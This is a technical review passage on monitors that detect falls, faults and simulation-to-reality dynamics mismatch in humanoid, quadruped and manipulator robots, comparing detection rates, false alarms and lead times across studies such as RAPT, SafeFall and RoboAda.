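The first version of the paper reported 24 anomalous runs on the real G1, with pushes, payloads, soft ground, different footwear and obstacles. The full monitor caught 18 of them and the LSTM-VAE caught 12. Within the full monitor, the learned model caught 16 and the range check caught 15, so 13 runs set off both, three set off only the model and two set off only the check. The model caught wall contacts and stumbles in which no reading left its normal range. There were no false alarms in the three nominal runs, but with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could have been as high as 63 percent.

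The current version is considerably larger. RAPT caught 56 of 63 anomalous runs, or 89 percent, and raised one false alarm in 15 nominal runs. The 95 percent confidence interval is 78 to 95 percent for the detection rate and, as calculated earlier, 0.2 to 32 percent for the false alarm rate. The monitor clearly detects most of the disturbances that the researchers tried. It is still unclear whether false alarms are rare enough to leave it on all day, and the 0.5 percent rate from simulation isn't enough to tell.

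These figures also do not show whether the alarms came in time. Munn and colleagues leave detection delays by category to a supplement, and the paper reports no lead time before a fall. The robot logs they released don't show this either, because the labels give the kind of fault but not when it began or when the robot fell. Several anomalous logs last only 1 to 22 control steps, at most 0.44 seconds, because the fault destabilized the robot at once, so an alarm could hardly have prevented anything. In one run that the researchers plot, the robot stumbles on soft ground and the score spikes at the failure itself.

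The simulated data would allow a better answer. Every simulated fault begins at step 50, and a run ends early if the robot falls, so anyone with the released files could calculate the delay and the lead time for each kind of fault.

### From an alarm to a cause

RAPT also helps identify what caused an alarm, the subject of the previous section. It uses integrated gradients, a method that gradually changes a baseline recording into the actual one and adds up how strongly the anomaly score responds to each reading along the way. This gives every channel a share of the score at each of the last 200 steps (four seconds). After a sudden shock, the shares are concentrated just before the alarm, while after a slow drift they are spread over the whole window.

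A language model then receives these shares, the joint movements and the speed command, and picks from 21 possible causes. On 16 real failures, its first choice was right 12 times without a camera image and 14 times with one. Its first three choices included the right cause 14 times without the image and all 16 times with it. Random guessing would be right about once in 21 attempts, so the shares evidently carry information. But the confidence interval for 12 out of 16 runs from 48 to 93 percent, and the two extra successes with an image could be luck. All 16 logs also came from failures that the monitor had already caught. Munn and colleagues present the diagnosis as an aid to an engineer's judgement and say that physically similar causes remain hard to separate.

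The monitor's clearest detection of a simulation-to-reality gap came during robot setup, when it exposed wrist controllers whose gains ($k_p$ and $k_d$ in the low-level control rule) were too low. The range check missed the error because the wrists stayed within their usual range. A fall predictor would probably have missed it too, since badly tuned wrists are unlikely to make a humanoid fall. The paper gives no measurements of this case, but engineers would want to find this kind of error in the first week of deployment.

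### Predicting the fall instead

A fall predictor learns from runs that ended in falls and runs that did not. Mungai, Prabhakaran and Grizzle (2023), in *Fall Prediction for Bipedal Robots*, built one for Digit, a 48-kilogram biped, to use when the robot is standing still. One network takes ten samples covering a quarter of a second and predicts whether the robot will fall. If it predicts a fall, two more networks estimate the time until it happens.

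The network was trained on simulated pushes to the robot's back, some lasting 0.075 seconds and others about a second. In runs that ended in a fall, every window from the start of the push was labelled as falling, which teaches the network to respond as early as possible. This also causes false alarms, but in one example, raising the probability required for an alarm from 0.5 to 0.9 cut the false positive rate from 27 percent to zero and shortened the average lead time only from 1.79 to 1.66 seconds.

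The researchers pushed the real Digit with a pole. The network correctly classified all 53 pushes that the robot withstood and all 28 that made it fall. With 95 percent confidence, the false positive rate is below 5.5 percent and the detection rate is above 90 percent, which is good evidence by the standards of hardware tests. The alarm came on average 0.99 seconds after the push began. The researchers could not measure how long before a fall it came, because they cut the motors when the robot began to fall and a gantry caught it.

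Prabhakaran and colleagues then ran the predictor live. In 200 simulated tests it raised no false alarms and gave an average lead time of 1.17 seconds, well above the required 0.2. When the alarm switched the robot to another controller, the robot avoided 97 percent of the falls it would otherwise have had. This recovery rate is more informative than the lead time, because the researchers count the robot as fallen only when its centre of mass is below a tenth of its initial height. The 1.17 seconds therefore include nearly the whole descent, and a warning halfway down would be of little use.

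The paper reports only 13 live trials on the robot but lists 14 pushes, seven of which the predictor flagged. The average lead time of 1.04 seconds is the network's estimate, not a measurement. The false positive rate is unknown because the recovery controller took over at every alarm, so nobody could tell whether the robot would have fallen without it. Any monitor that acts on its alarms has this problem, but a simulator can avoid it by repeating the same push with the alarm disconnected.

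When Prabhakaran and colleagues pushed the simulated robot from new directions, at 16 places, the original network's false positive rate rose from zero to 8 percent, and to 13 percent for pushes from the side. Further training on side pushes brought the rate back to nearly zero but cut the average lead time on the original pushes from 1.52 to 1.18 seconds. All these tests involved pushing a standing robot. None changed a motor, a load or the floor, so the zero false positive rate cannot be assumed to hold for a robot whose dynamics differ from the simulator's.

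### How a good controller hides a growing fault

Mungai and Grizzle say slowly growing faults are hard to detect because the controller masks them and because their early data look much like healthy data, a problem they call crowding.

An invented robot shows how much warning masking can cost. It weighs 470 newtons, stands upright with its centre of mass 1 metre above the ankles, and has toes 0.1 metres in front of them. A horizontal force at the height of the centre of mass pushes it forward and grows by 1 newton every second. The controller resists with an ankle torque $K\theta$, where $\theta$ is the lean and $K$ the stiffness. The foot can supply at most $470 \times 0.1 = 47$ newton-metres before the heel lifts, so the lean at the moment control fails is

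$$\theta_{\max} = \frac{47}{K}$$

With $K = 2{,}000$ newton-metres per radian, the robot withstands the push for 36 seconds and leans by at most 1.3 degrees. With $K = 5{,}000$, it lasts 43 seconds and leans by at most about half a degree. The better controller therefore resists a stronger push while leaning less. Once the ankle can't produce any more torque, an excess lean of 1 degree grows to 20 degrees in about 1.2 seconds. A detector that monitors posture would miss the 43 seconds of warning and have only about one second left to respond.

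Meanwhile, the ankle torque has been rising the whole time. After 20 seconds the stiffer controller is supplying 22 newton-metres, and the robot's posture accounts for only about 2 of them. A momentum observer would show the other 20 as unexplained torque more than 20 seconds before the fall. This is the main argument for running a mismatch monitor as well as a fall predictor.

Mungai and Grizzle's own measurements cover a much shorter span. They simulated a standing robot with four links and pushed it either for 0.075 seconds or for a full second. Two detectors, each set to produce no false alarms, gave these average lead times:

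| Training and test data | Nearest-neighbour detector | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt pushes only | 0.46 s | 0.48 s |
| Slow pushes only | 0.91 s | 0.97 s |
| Both together | 0.50 s | 0.65 s |

Slow pushes left more time in seconds, since they take longer to topple the robot. If mixing the two kinds of push did no harm, each detector's lead time should be near the midpoint of its two values above, about 0.69 seconds for one and 0.73 for the other. The last row shows lower lead times for both, presumably because one setting now has to serve both kinds of push without raising false alarms. The researchers propose identifying the kind of push first and then using a detector made for it.

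A one-second push is still fast compared with a motor that warms up over ten minutes. None of the fall predictors described here has been tested on a fault that slow, so any estimate of the masking effect in ordinary wear comes from calculation, not measurement.

### Warnings that come when the fall is certain

*SafeFall* aims to limit damage when a warning comes too late to save the robot's balance. Its predictor runs on a walking G1 and switches control to a second policy only when it predicts an unavoidable fall. The second policy makes the robot land on its sturdier parts. In simulation, this reduced the peak contact force by 68 percent compared with letting the walking policy continue. On hardware, it reduced the peak impulse by 22 percent compared with a robot that only damps its joints.

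The training runs combine up to three of six possible causes of a fall: sensor noise, pushes, slips, trips, delays of up to 200 milliseconds, and altered dynamics such as joints with a fifth of their normal stiffness. Several of these are simulation-to-reality gaps. But the network has only two outputs, safe and falling, so an operator cannot tell from them which cause was at work.

"Unavoidable" has a particular meaning here. Nobody tests whether some other controller could have saved the robot. The labels simply count back from the moment of impact. The first two thirds of each run are safe, the last fraction of a second is falling, and training ignores the stretch in between. Changing the length of the last part moves the alarm:

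| Part of the run labelled as falling | Stable states misclassified | Lead time before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Last 0.1 s | 0.04% | 0.29 s |
| Last 0.2 s | 0.06% | 0.41 s |
| Last 0.4 s | 0.16% | 0.70 s |
| Last third, with no part ignored | 4.1% | 1.22 s |

An error rate of 0.06 percent still comes to 1.8 misclassified states per minute. These errors probably occur in clusters, and mostly in the violent runs of the test set, so an undisturbed robot should have far fewer. But a false alarm makes the humanoid drop to the floor when it was not about to fall. Push tests on the real G1 produced no false alarms, though the paper does not give the number of pushes. The predictor also had to be retrained for a walking policy with a different gait, and the system works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground.

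Ju and colleagues built a predictor that estimates whether the robot will stay upright over a short horizon. They argue that labels based on the final outcome limit the lead time, because such a label begins only when the outcome is settled, and by then it may be too late to land upright. Compared with an earlier predictor that used final-outcome labels, theirs detected more falls and warned roughly 30 to 60 percent earlier at the same rate of false alarms per episode. They also ran a small but proper hardware test, in which a LimX Oli humanoid attempted 13 side flips and failed five. The predictor flagged all five failures and none of the eight successes. The average lead time of 0.544 seconds is measured to the end of the corresponding simulation, not to the real impact. With only eight successes, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 31 percent.

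### Whether a backup controller could still save the robot

A more useful alarm would sound while there is still time to act. In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) train a monitor for the G1 that, unlike the fall predictors above, predicts whether the robot would be standing still within three seconds if a balancing policy took over now. The monitor can be used with any walking policy because its prediction depends only on the robot's current state and the balancing policy.

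Such a monitor needs examples of states near the limit of what the balancing policy can handle, which ordinary walking rarely produces. So the researchers train an explorer that pushes the simulated robot towards states where the monitor's classification is uncertain, and away from those it already classifies as unrecoverable. After 30 rounds, the monitor identified 89 percent of the recoverable states in a set of hard pushes, up from 67 percent. It classifies states that are still unlike its training data as unrecoverable, which makes it cautious.

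In simulation, with 4,096 runs at each push strength, the monitor raised no alarms during undisturbed walking and predicted every fall. Under the hardest pushes, the torso hit the ground an average of 0.58 seconds after a confident prediction. The monitor activates the balancing policy at a lower threshold than the one for a confident prediction, so the policy starts earlier. This prevented only some of the falls, reducing the share of runs that ended in a fall under the hardest pushes from 12.2 to 8.9 percent.

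Feng and colleagues then gave the walking policy severe sensor noise and blackouts, which amounts to a large sensing gap. Without pushes, 35 percent of runs ended in a fall, and the monitor reduced this to 10.6 percent. It intervened in 93 percent of runs, far more than the 35 percent that fell without it. Most of these interventions would be false alarms if the goal were to predict falls, but nearly all would be correct if it were to detect a mismatch, although the monitor responds only to how unsteady the robot has become and not to the sensor faults themselves. For the real G1, they give only a qualitative demonstration.

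### A missing leg

Quadrupeds can often keep going after a failure that would topple a biped, so the aim is to identify the damaged limb and change gait. *Learning-Based Fault Detection for Legged Robots in Remote Dynamic Environments* (Stewart-Height, Jahagirdar and Matni, 2026) uses recordings from a real Minitaur, a small four-legged robot. The robot was intact in 70 of the 170 trials and had lost one leg in the other 100. A small network learns to reconstruct four readings from a healthy leg (position, speed and the currents of its two motors) and flags any sample it reconstructs badly.

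The detector flagged 99.9 percent of the damaged samples when the left front leg was missing and 96.9 percent when the right front leg was missing, but it also flagged 15.6 and 17.5 percent of the healthy samples, respectively. At 60 samples per second, an intact robot would set off nine or ten false alarms every second. The researchers chose the threshold to favour catching damage. Raising an alarm only when more than half the samples in a second are flagged might remove most of these false alarms, provided that they do not come in long runs, but nobody has tested this on the recordings.

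The test is also easier than detecting a real breakdown. The damaged robot was already hopping with a three-legged gait designed for it, so the network had to tell two gaits apart rather than notice a leg failing mid-stride. It worked offline, on complete recordings. The paper reports that it identifies a damaged limb in less than two minutes, but this figure is not a detection delay in the sense used here.

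A policy trained in simulation can learn to recognize such faults directly, because the simulator provides labels for the disabled joints. *FT-WBC* (2026) trains a network to compute a fault probability for each of a quadruped's twelve leg joints from proprioception, and passes these probabilities to the policy. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) trains a similar classifier on a window of recent observations, on the grounds that a single measurement does not always reveal a failed motor.

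An engineer should not read these outputs as fault probabilities on the real robot, because they depend on how common faults were in training. Suppose half of the training runs contain a fault in a given joint, and the network gives a fault there a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If that joint is faulty in only one of every thousand real runs, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9 percent.

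### Lead times side by side

In tests of fall predictors, walking and standing robots raise the alarm about 0.3 to 1.7 seconds before they fall, but nearly all of those times come from simulation. Only one monitor covered here looks for the simulation-to-reality mismatch itself on a walking humanoid. Its detection rate on hardware is good, but no lead time is available. The lead times below are also measured to different events, from the first contact of any part other than the feet to a body lying on the floor, so small differences between rows mean little.

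| Monitor | What it detected | False positives | Lead time | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAPT (Munn and colleagues) | 72% of runs with sensor, software or physical disturbances | 0.5% of runs, threshold chosen after the test | Not reported | Simulation |
| RAPT (Munn and colleagues) | 56 of 63 anomalous runs | 1 of 15 runs | Not reported | G1 hardware |
| Mungai and Grizzle | Falls from abrupt or slow pushes while standing | None | 0.46–0.48 s abrupt, 0.91–0.97 s slow | Simulation |
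| Mungai and colleagues | 28 of 28 falls from pushes while standing | 0 of 53 runs | Undefined: a gantry caught the robot | Digit hardware |
| Prabhakaran and colleagues | Falls from pushes while standing; 97% then avoided | None | 1.17 s | Simulation |
| Prabhakaran and colleagues | 7 pushes flagged as leading to a fall | Unknown | 1.04 s, estimated by the network | Digit hardware |
| *SafeFall* | Falls while walking, judged unavoidable | 0.06% of stable states | 0.41 s | Simulation |
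| Feng and colleagues | Every fall from pushes while walking | None in undisturbed walking | 0.58 s under the hardest pushes | Simulation |
| Ju and colleagues | 5 of 5 failed side flips | 0 of 8 successful flips | 0.54 s, to the end of the matching simulation | LimX Oli hardware |
| Stewart-Height and colleagues | 97–99.9% of samples from a robot missing a front leg | 16–18% of healthy samples | Not reported | Minitaur hardware, analysed offline |

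## Do manipulation systems notice the change before the task fails?

A robot arm often fails more slowly than a walking robot. An arm that moves too weakly may keep reaching for a basket until time runs out, though a robot hand can drop an object in a fraction of a second. Several methods detect changed dynamics early enough to prevent many of the slow failures in simulation, but researchers have hardly measured this on hardware.

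### The Rubik's cube hand

The best-known early evidence comes from OpenAI. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a policy for a five-fingered hand, trained entirely in simulation using domain randomization whose ranges widened automatically as the policy improved. The policy remembers earlier steps but never receives the physical parameters. To test whether it learns about them during a run, the researchers simulated 10,000 trials of 50 cube flips each, where a flip brings a different face of the cube to the top. After the 10th and the 30th flip, they either erased the policy's memory, drew new values for the randomized physical parameters, or locked a random joint of the hand.

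In undisturbed trials, the first flip took longest, and the average time then fell by about 1.6 seconds to roughly 4 seconds per flip. After each disturbance, the time jumped and then fell again. The probability of failure stayed close to zero when the researchers erased the memory, but rose when they changed the physics and left the memory intact. A locked joint caused a large rise, which faded over many flips.

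Changing the physics, which leaves the policy with outdated information, did more harm than erasing its memory, which leaves it with none. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the policy kept making movements that suited the old conditions. If so, the policy detects the change partly through movements that go wrong, since these supply the evidence for updating its memory. Some trials end before the update can help, so the policy's own adaptation is a poor basis for a warning.

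The failure spike may also have occurred because the change made the task harder. Trials with difficult physics are more likely to fail before the tenth flip, so those still running have easier conditions than average, and redrawing the conditions at random tends to make them harder. A locked joint also makes the task harder, even for a policy that has adapted to it. The researchers averaged flip times only over trials that completed all 50 flips, which avoids the bias from early failures but excludes every trial that failed.

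### What the hand's memory contains

Akkaya and colleagues also trained small classifiers to predict from the policy's memory whether a physical parameter was above or below its average. At the start of a run, the classifiers did little better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. After a few seconds, their accuracy was more than 80 percent for the cube's size but only 50 to 60 percent for its mass. When a classifier chose among eight size ranges, its uncertainty fell by about 0.9 bits in under five seconds, equivalent to narrowing eight equally likely ranges to about four.

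The researchers think the memory mainly stores information the policy needs for its task. A heavier cube makes this task only slightly harder, whereas a policy that tosses a block in the hand stores more about mass. A detector that reads the cube policy's memory could therefore detect a larger cube but miss a heavier one. The researchers also tested the classifiers in worlds whose physics stayed constant, so the five seconds measure how long identification takes from a fresh start, not how long it takes after a change.

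On the real hand, the policy seemed more likely to drop the cube early in a trial. Akkaya and colleagues presume that the policy's memory did not yet hold enough information about the cube. They did not count these drops, and with ten trials per policy, a count would have been weak evidence. They built a separate monitoring system that recorded and displayed the sensor data live to find broken tendons and other damage.

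### Inferring which command the robot carried out

*RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a more recent method, makes the estimate explicit and includes the possibility that nothing has changed. It starts from pretrained policies that plan movements from camera images and send out a chunk of commands before planning again. Images don't show that a joint has weakened or that a box is unusually heavy, so the policy often plans the right movement but the arm falls short. RoboAda corrects the policy's commands without changing the policy.

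After each chunk, an inverse-dynamics model trained on the unchanged robot takes the measured motion and infers the command $\nu$ that would have produced it on that robot. RoboAda pairs this with the command $x$ that the robot actually received. For each direction of movement, it then considers three hypotheses:

$$H_0:\ \nu=x,\qquad H_1:\ \nu=ax+b,\qquad H_2:\ \nu=ax+b(z)$$

Under $H_0$, nothing has changed. Under $H_1$, the robot scales every command by a gain $a$ and shifts it by an offset $b$. Under $H_2$, the offset depends on the robot's state $z$, as it would if a load started to act when the gripper closed. RoboAda starts near $a=1$ and $b=0$ and fits both values to recent pairs, giving older pairs less weight.

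Each hypothesis earns its weight by prediction. Before RoboAda uses the new pairs for fitting, every hypothesis $m$ assigns a probability $p_m$ to each new value of $\nu$, and these update its evidence $L_m$ and weight $w_m$:

$$L_m \leftarrow 0.6\,L_m+0.25\sum_s\log p_m(\nu_s),\qquad w_m=\frac{e^{L_m}}{\sum_k e^{L_k}}$$

The test relies on data not yet used to fit the hypothesis, so a flexible hypothesis can't gain weight merely by fitting noise. The factor 0.6 reduces the influence of old evidence, so the weights can shift again after a later change. RoboAda then chooses the commands that minimize the expected squared difference between the planned and actual movement, averaged over the weighted hypotheses.

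The study of altered command interfaces described earlier also compared several explanations, including "no alteration", but it only labelled recordings. RoboAda estimates the size of the change and acts on it while the robot runs.

### One update for an arm that moves half as far

Suppose the policy plans 16 steps of 1 centimetre, and the arm moves only half a centimetre in each. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses only $H_0$ and a version of $H_1$ with a gain but no offset. The inferred commands have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 centimetres, and $H_1$ starts with a gain of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

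Both hypotheses predict 1 centimetre for the first chunk, but $H_1$ has a wider spread, $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.5^2}=0.58$ centimetres, so it gives the observed half centimetre a higher probability. The difference in log-probability is 0.36 per step. Multiplying this by 16 steps and by 0.25 gives a total difference of 1.43 in favour of $H_1$, so $H_1$ gets a weight of 0.81 and "nothing has changed" gets 0.19.

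RoboAda now fits the gain and gets 0.51, slightly above the true value because the starting assumption still has some influence. For a planned movement $p$, the best command is

$$x^\star = p\,\frac{w_0+w_1a}{w_0+w_1(a^2+v)}$$

where $v$ is the remaining variance of the gain, here 0.0055. The result is 1.48 centimetres. This is less than the 2 centimetres that a full correction would need, because "nothing has changed" still has some weight.

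| Chunk | Command per step | Actual movement per step | Weight of "nothing has changed" afterwards | Fitted gain afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 cm | 0.50 cm | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 1.48 cm | 0.74 cm | below 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.97 cm | 0.99 cm | below 0.001 | 0.50 |

In the second chunk, $H_0$ predicts 1.48 centimetres and $H_1$ predicts 0.76. The inferred command is 0.74, which settles the matter.

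The researchers' simulated tests are harder than this example because the commands vary and RoboAda must also estimate the noise and the offset. With true gains of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the fitted gain reached the true value within four to six chunks, or 64 to 96 steps. When nothing had changed, the fitted gain stayed at 1.0.

### What the correction recovers and what it costs

Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested five policies on LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark, under eleven physical changes. These included delays, weakened joints, weaker responses to commands and a downward force of 35 newtons on the hand while it held an object. Adding the RoboAda correction raised average success from 27.8 percent to 62.9 percent. Each policy ran the same 4,400 episodes with and without the correction, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain.

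When a task fails slowly, the estimate has time to settle. In two episodes the researchers illustrate, the original policy ran out of time after 280 and 520 steps, while the corrected one finished after 167 and 217. A method that needs up to 96 steps to estimate the change can still save such a task, but it would be too slow for an object that slips from the gripper within a few steps.

When nothing had changed, RoboAda lowered success by at most 4.0 percentage points. This loss shows how much false alarms hurt a system that acts on its own estimates. On Cosmos Policy, one of the five policies, RoboAda raised success under a selection of the changes from 33.0 to 69.6 percent and kept success on the unchanged robot at 95.0 percent. The best competing method reached 52.3 percent under the same changes but lowered success on the unchanged robot to 81.3 percent. A competitor modelled on Rapid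 Motor Adaptation reached 44.8 percent under the changes and 90.0 percent without them.

To see what the hypothesis "nothing has changed" contributes, the researchers also ran Cosmos Policy with one hypothesis at a time, both under lasting physical changes and under random command disturbances that averaged zero.

| Hypotheses in use | Success with random disturbances | Success under physical changes |
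|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 58.9% | 26.7% |
| Constant gain and offset only | 50.9% | 75.6% |
| State-dependent offset only | 31.2% | 76.8% |
| All three, weighted | 62.8% | 75.6% |

Under real changes, all the versions with a correction did about equally well. Under random disturbances, the version with a single hypothesis corrected for noise as if it were a change, and the robot did worse than with no correction. Including the hypothesis that nothing has changed therefore helps by avoiding false alarms.

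An engineer could build an alarm from these quantities, but the weight of $H_0$ alone would not be enough. With random disturbances, the three weights stay close to a third each, so a fairly low weight doesn't mean the dynamics have changed. A safer alarm would require both a low weight and a gain or offset outside its range in nominal runs. Zhang, Jin and colleagues set no such threshold, so the four to six chunks are the time to an accurate estimate, and an alarm could sound earlier.

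The fitted gain is also worth logging. At a gain of 0.5, the largest planned movements need commands beyond the permitted limit. An operator who sees the gain fall from 0.8 to 0.6 would know that the arm is nearing the limit of what it can compensate for, even though it still completes its tasks.

### Imagined against observed futures

Cosmos Policy provides another signal, which RoboAda doesn't use. With each chunk of commands, it also predicts the camera images and robot state at the end of the chunk. Comparing these with the actual images and state gives a prediction error over the whole chunk instead of a single step. For example, if the arm moves half as far as normal in response to each command, it covers about half the predicted distance.

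Zhang, Jin and colleagues left the commands uncorrected and measured how well this difference separates episodes with changed physics from unchanged ones. The AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00 for changes in gain and controller stiffness, constant forces, delays of four or more steps, and all but the smallest offsets. For payloads it was only 0.78 to 0.83.

The payload acts only after the grasp. Before then, the arm moves normally and the imagined future comes true, so that part of the episode contains no evidence of the load. This alone could account for the lower score. If the scores of changed and unchanged episodes follow bell curves with the same spread and averages $d$ standard deviations apart, then

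$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.97 corresponds to $d=2.66$. If a score averages the differences over an episode and the change acts during only half of it, $d$ falls to 1.33 and the AUROC to 0.83.

The timing of a warning matters more than the score. A monitor of the arm's motion can't detect an object's weight until the arm lifts it, so the warning has to come between the lift and the failure. Comparing futures takes up part of that time because the observed future is complete only at the end of the chunk. One or two chunks may be early enough if the arm sags and slowly misses the basket, but if the object slips as soon as it leaves the table, the alarm comes at the same time as the failure. As a precaution, the robot could lift an unfamiliar object by a centimetre and wait for one comparison before carrying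 it further.

Even an AUROC of 1.00 for whole episodes doesn't show that the alarm comes before the failure. The uncorrected policy failed in about three quarters of the changed episodes and in few of the unchanged ones, so the difference between futures may partly reflect the failures themselves. Scoring each episode after its third chunk, for example, and only if the task could still succeed, would distinguish detecting the change early from recognizing a failure already under way.

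All these tests ran in simulation, with changes to the simulator standing in for the differences between a real robot and its training simulator. This favours the method in one respect, because the inverse-dynamics model was trained on the same simulated robot that counts as unchanged. On real hardware, a model trained in simulation would be slightly wrong from the first chunk, and the method could stop giving weight to "nothing has changed" even when the robot is healthy. As with other residuals, the remedy is to fit the model to verified healthy runs.

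A test with a simulated two-armed robot suggests that such a calibration can be done with few runs. The researchers used 53 nominal runs to fit a simple correction for each joint. Constant offsets of 1.7 to 2.9 degrees in the commanded joint angles reduced the original policy's success to 13.8 percent, and RoboAda raised it to 78.5 percent. Zhang, Jin and colleagues say the next step is a study on a real robot.

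### When an error signal is not yet a detector

*Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant of PushT, the simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into place. A learned forward model predicts the results of possible pushes, and a planner picks the best sequence. One of the paper's replanning rules is to make a new plan whenever the observed positions differ from the predicted ones by more than a threshold.

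The researchers trained the model on a table where the block stopped almost as soon as the pusher did, then reduced the damping so that the block slid farther. They also ran a planner that used the simulator itself for its predictions, which shows how much of the loss an accurate model could have avoided.

| Distance the block travels after the pusher stops | Steps on which the error rule fires | Tasks solved with the learned model, of 64 | Tasks solved with exact predictions, of 64 |
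|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 pixels (as in training) | 10% | 33.7 | 60 |
| 7.9 pixels | 21% | 23.0 | 55 |
| 13.7 pixels | 30% | 11.3 | 56 |
| 22.3 pixels | 45% | 5.0 | 45 |
| 28.7 pixels | 56% | 4.0 | 44 |

The figures for tasks solved in this table come from planners that replanned at every step. The last four rows show the changes that Zhang, Liu and colleagues call mild. The error rule fires more often with each of these changes, but the researchers write, "We do not call this detection", because they measured neither a false alarm rate nor a delay.

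A rough calculation supports their caution. On an unchanged table, the rule fires about three times in a 35-step episode, so treating each firing as an alarm would give a false alarm in nearly every such episode. The threshold is low because the rule is meant to decide when to plan again. An alarm could instead require at least seven firings in 30 steps. If firings were independent, this would give a false alarm in 2.6 percent of unchanged episodes and catch 45 percent of episodes with the mildest change and nearly all with the largest.

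But 30 steps are almost the whole episode, so an alarm that counts for 30 steps before going off would usually come after the outcome was settled. On the unchanged table, the planner that replanned at every step achieved about four fifths of its successes within the first ten steps.

The firings aren't independent either. The rule fires on about 5 percent of steps when the pusher is away from the block and on about 20 percent when the pusher is touching the block or about to. An episode that needs more pushing therefore produces more firings, even if the damping is normal. An engineer would have to compare its count with those from nominal episodes that contain similar amounts of contact.

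The earlier PushT diagnostics study measured how well prediction errors separated normal from altered recordings, without changing any physical parameter. Zhang, Liu and colleagues changed one but did not measure the separation. A good test of a detector would do both, with a threshold fixed in advance.

Replanning with the same wrong model after an alarm recovered little of the lost performance. At the largest mild change, the error rule solved 4.3 tasks on average, about as many as replanning at every step. Planning with the exact simulator still solved 44, so most of the loss came from the model. The useful response to an alarm here would have been to correct the model or stop.

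### Insertion and added loads on real arms

There is little evidence from real robots on manipulation. Some studies test alarms on controllers that did not come from a simulator, others transfer policies from a simulator without testing an alarm, and hardly any do both.

One of the clearer examples of an alarm comes from inserting USB and power plugs. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control*, trained a policy on 100 demonstrations of each task. It predicts the arm's next movements together with the forces and torques at the gripper. Fifty times per second, the detector compares the predicted values $\hat F_t$ with the measured ones $F_t$ and sounds if

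$$\|\hat F_t-F_t\|_1>c$$

The left side adds up the absolute differences of three forces and three torques, and $c$ is the threshold. An alarm pauses the robot so that a person can demonstrate a correction. The sum mixes newtons with newton-metres, so a builder should scale the six values first. Otherwise, the small torques from a tilted plug will barely affect the total.

Huang and colleagues report that the full system, including the corrections it learned from people, raised average success by over 37 percent compared with other training methods. That figure doesn't measure the alarm's accuracy. The share of alarms that are genuine would also depend on how often attempts fail. If the alarm caught every failure and sounded in 1 percent of successful attempts, about 99 percent of alarms would be genuine with half of all attempts failing, and about 84 percent with one in twenty failing. The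 demonstrations for the real tasks came from the real arm, so the alarm detects unusual contact, not a difference from a simulator.

Contact forces are hard to interpret because a successful insertion also needs force. *CoTacWAM* (2026) describes a plug that meets strong resistance both when it seats properly and when it hits the panel beside the socket. Its detector therefore uses the recent history of touch and movement, and confirms a failure only if the score stays high for a while. Bhavnashri, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Task aware Dynamic Movement Primitives for failure detection and recovery*, first classify whether a peg is approaching, aligning or entering its hole, with 95 percent accuracy. They then measure how far the forces depart from normal, allowing for their usual variation and correlation. A departure starts a spiral search for the hole, which corrected sideways errors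 of up to 3 millimetres on their real setup. These errors involve a misplaced part, so correcting them is little evidence that the method can detect changed dynamics.

Jaszczuk and Figueroa (2025), in *Rapid Mismatch Estimation via Neural Network Informed Variational Inference*, study a problem closer to the dynamics gap. They monitor the unexplained joint torque of a real seven-joint arm while a person adds heavy items to a basket at its end or removes them. The system detects a new load when this torque rises quickly and then levels off at a high value, so a brief push does not count. It then records 200 milliseconds of torque readings. A network trained on 350 simulations makes a first estimate of the mass and centre of mass, and a second calculation refines both and estimates their uncertainty. The arm adapts within about 400 milliseconds, without a force sensor.

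That is fast enough to help before many tasks fail, but the arm uses a controller derived from a physical model, not a policy trained in simulation. The rule for telling loads from pushes also limits detection. Friction that grows over several weeks never produces a quick rise, and a person who leans steadily on the gripper could look like a payload.

Other monitors look for failing tasks, whatever the cause. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) trains a model only on nominal runs and uses its forecast errors to detect failures. In recordings of real two-armed robots handling data-centre cables, this worked better than five earlier methods. *RAFAIL* (2026) instead monitors the relationships between objects that matter for the task, on the grounds that a general anomaly detector can react to a harmless change in the scene and miss a small but serious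 contact error. On three real tasks, its balanced accuracy was 73.4 percent, against 65.2 percent for the best alternative. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm, so a detector that caught 80 percent of failures and raised alarms in a third of successful runs would score about 73 percent.

Such monitors may also respond too late to prevent a failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states that its monitor, Sentinel, is meant to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them. *Foresight*, also tested on real robots, relies on a large pretrained model that may be too slow for fast tasks.

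### Objects turning in a real hand

The evidence from policies that did transfer from simulation comes from in-hand rotation. *In-Hand Object Rotation via Rapid Motor Adaptation* (2022) reports a run in which someone replaced the object in a real robot hand every 30 seconds, using six objects in all. One of the eight numbers in the policy's internal estimate (the latent context) followed the object's diameter, and another followed its mass. The estimate therefore responded to real physical changes, as a quadruped's did on an oily floor.

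The first number is not yet reliable as an alarm, because in the same run it also changed while an irregular object was turning. Such an object's apparent diameter depends on which way it faces, so a threshold tight enough to detect a slightly larger object could also be crossed during the normal rotation of an uneven one. Averaging over a full turn might help, but the hand could drop the object before the turn is complete. *Robust In-Hand Manipulation via Priors in Reinforcement Learning and Mechanical Design* (2026) transfers a policy with a similar eight-number context, also inferred from joint positions and targets alone, so engineers could log it without adding a sensor.

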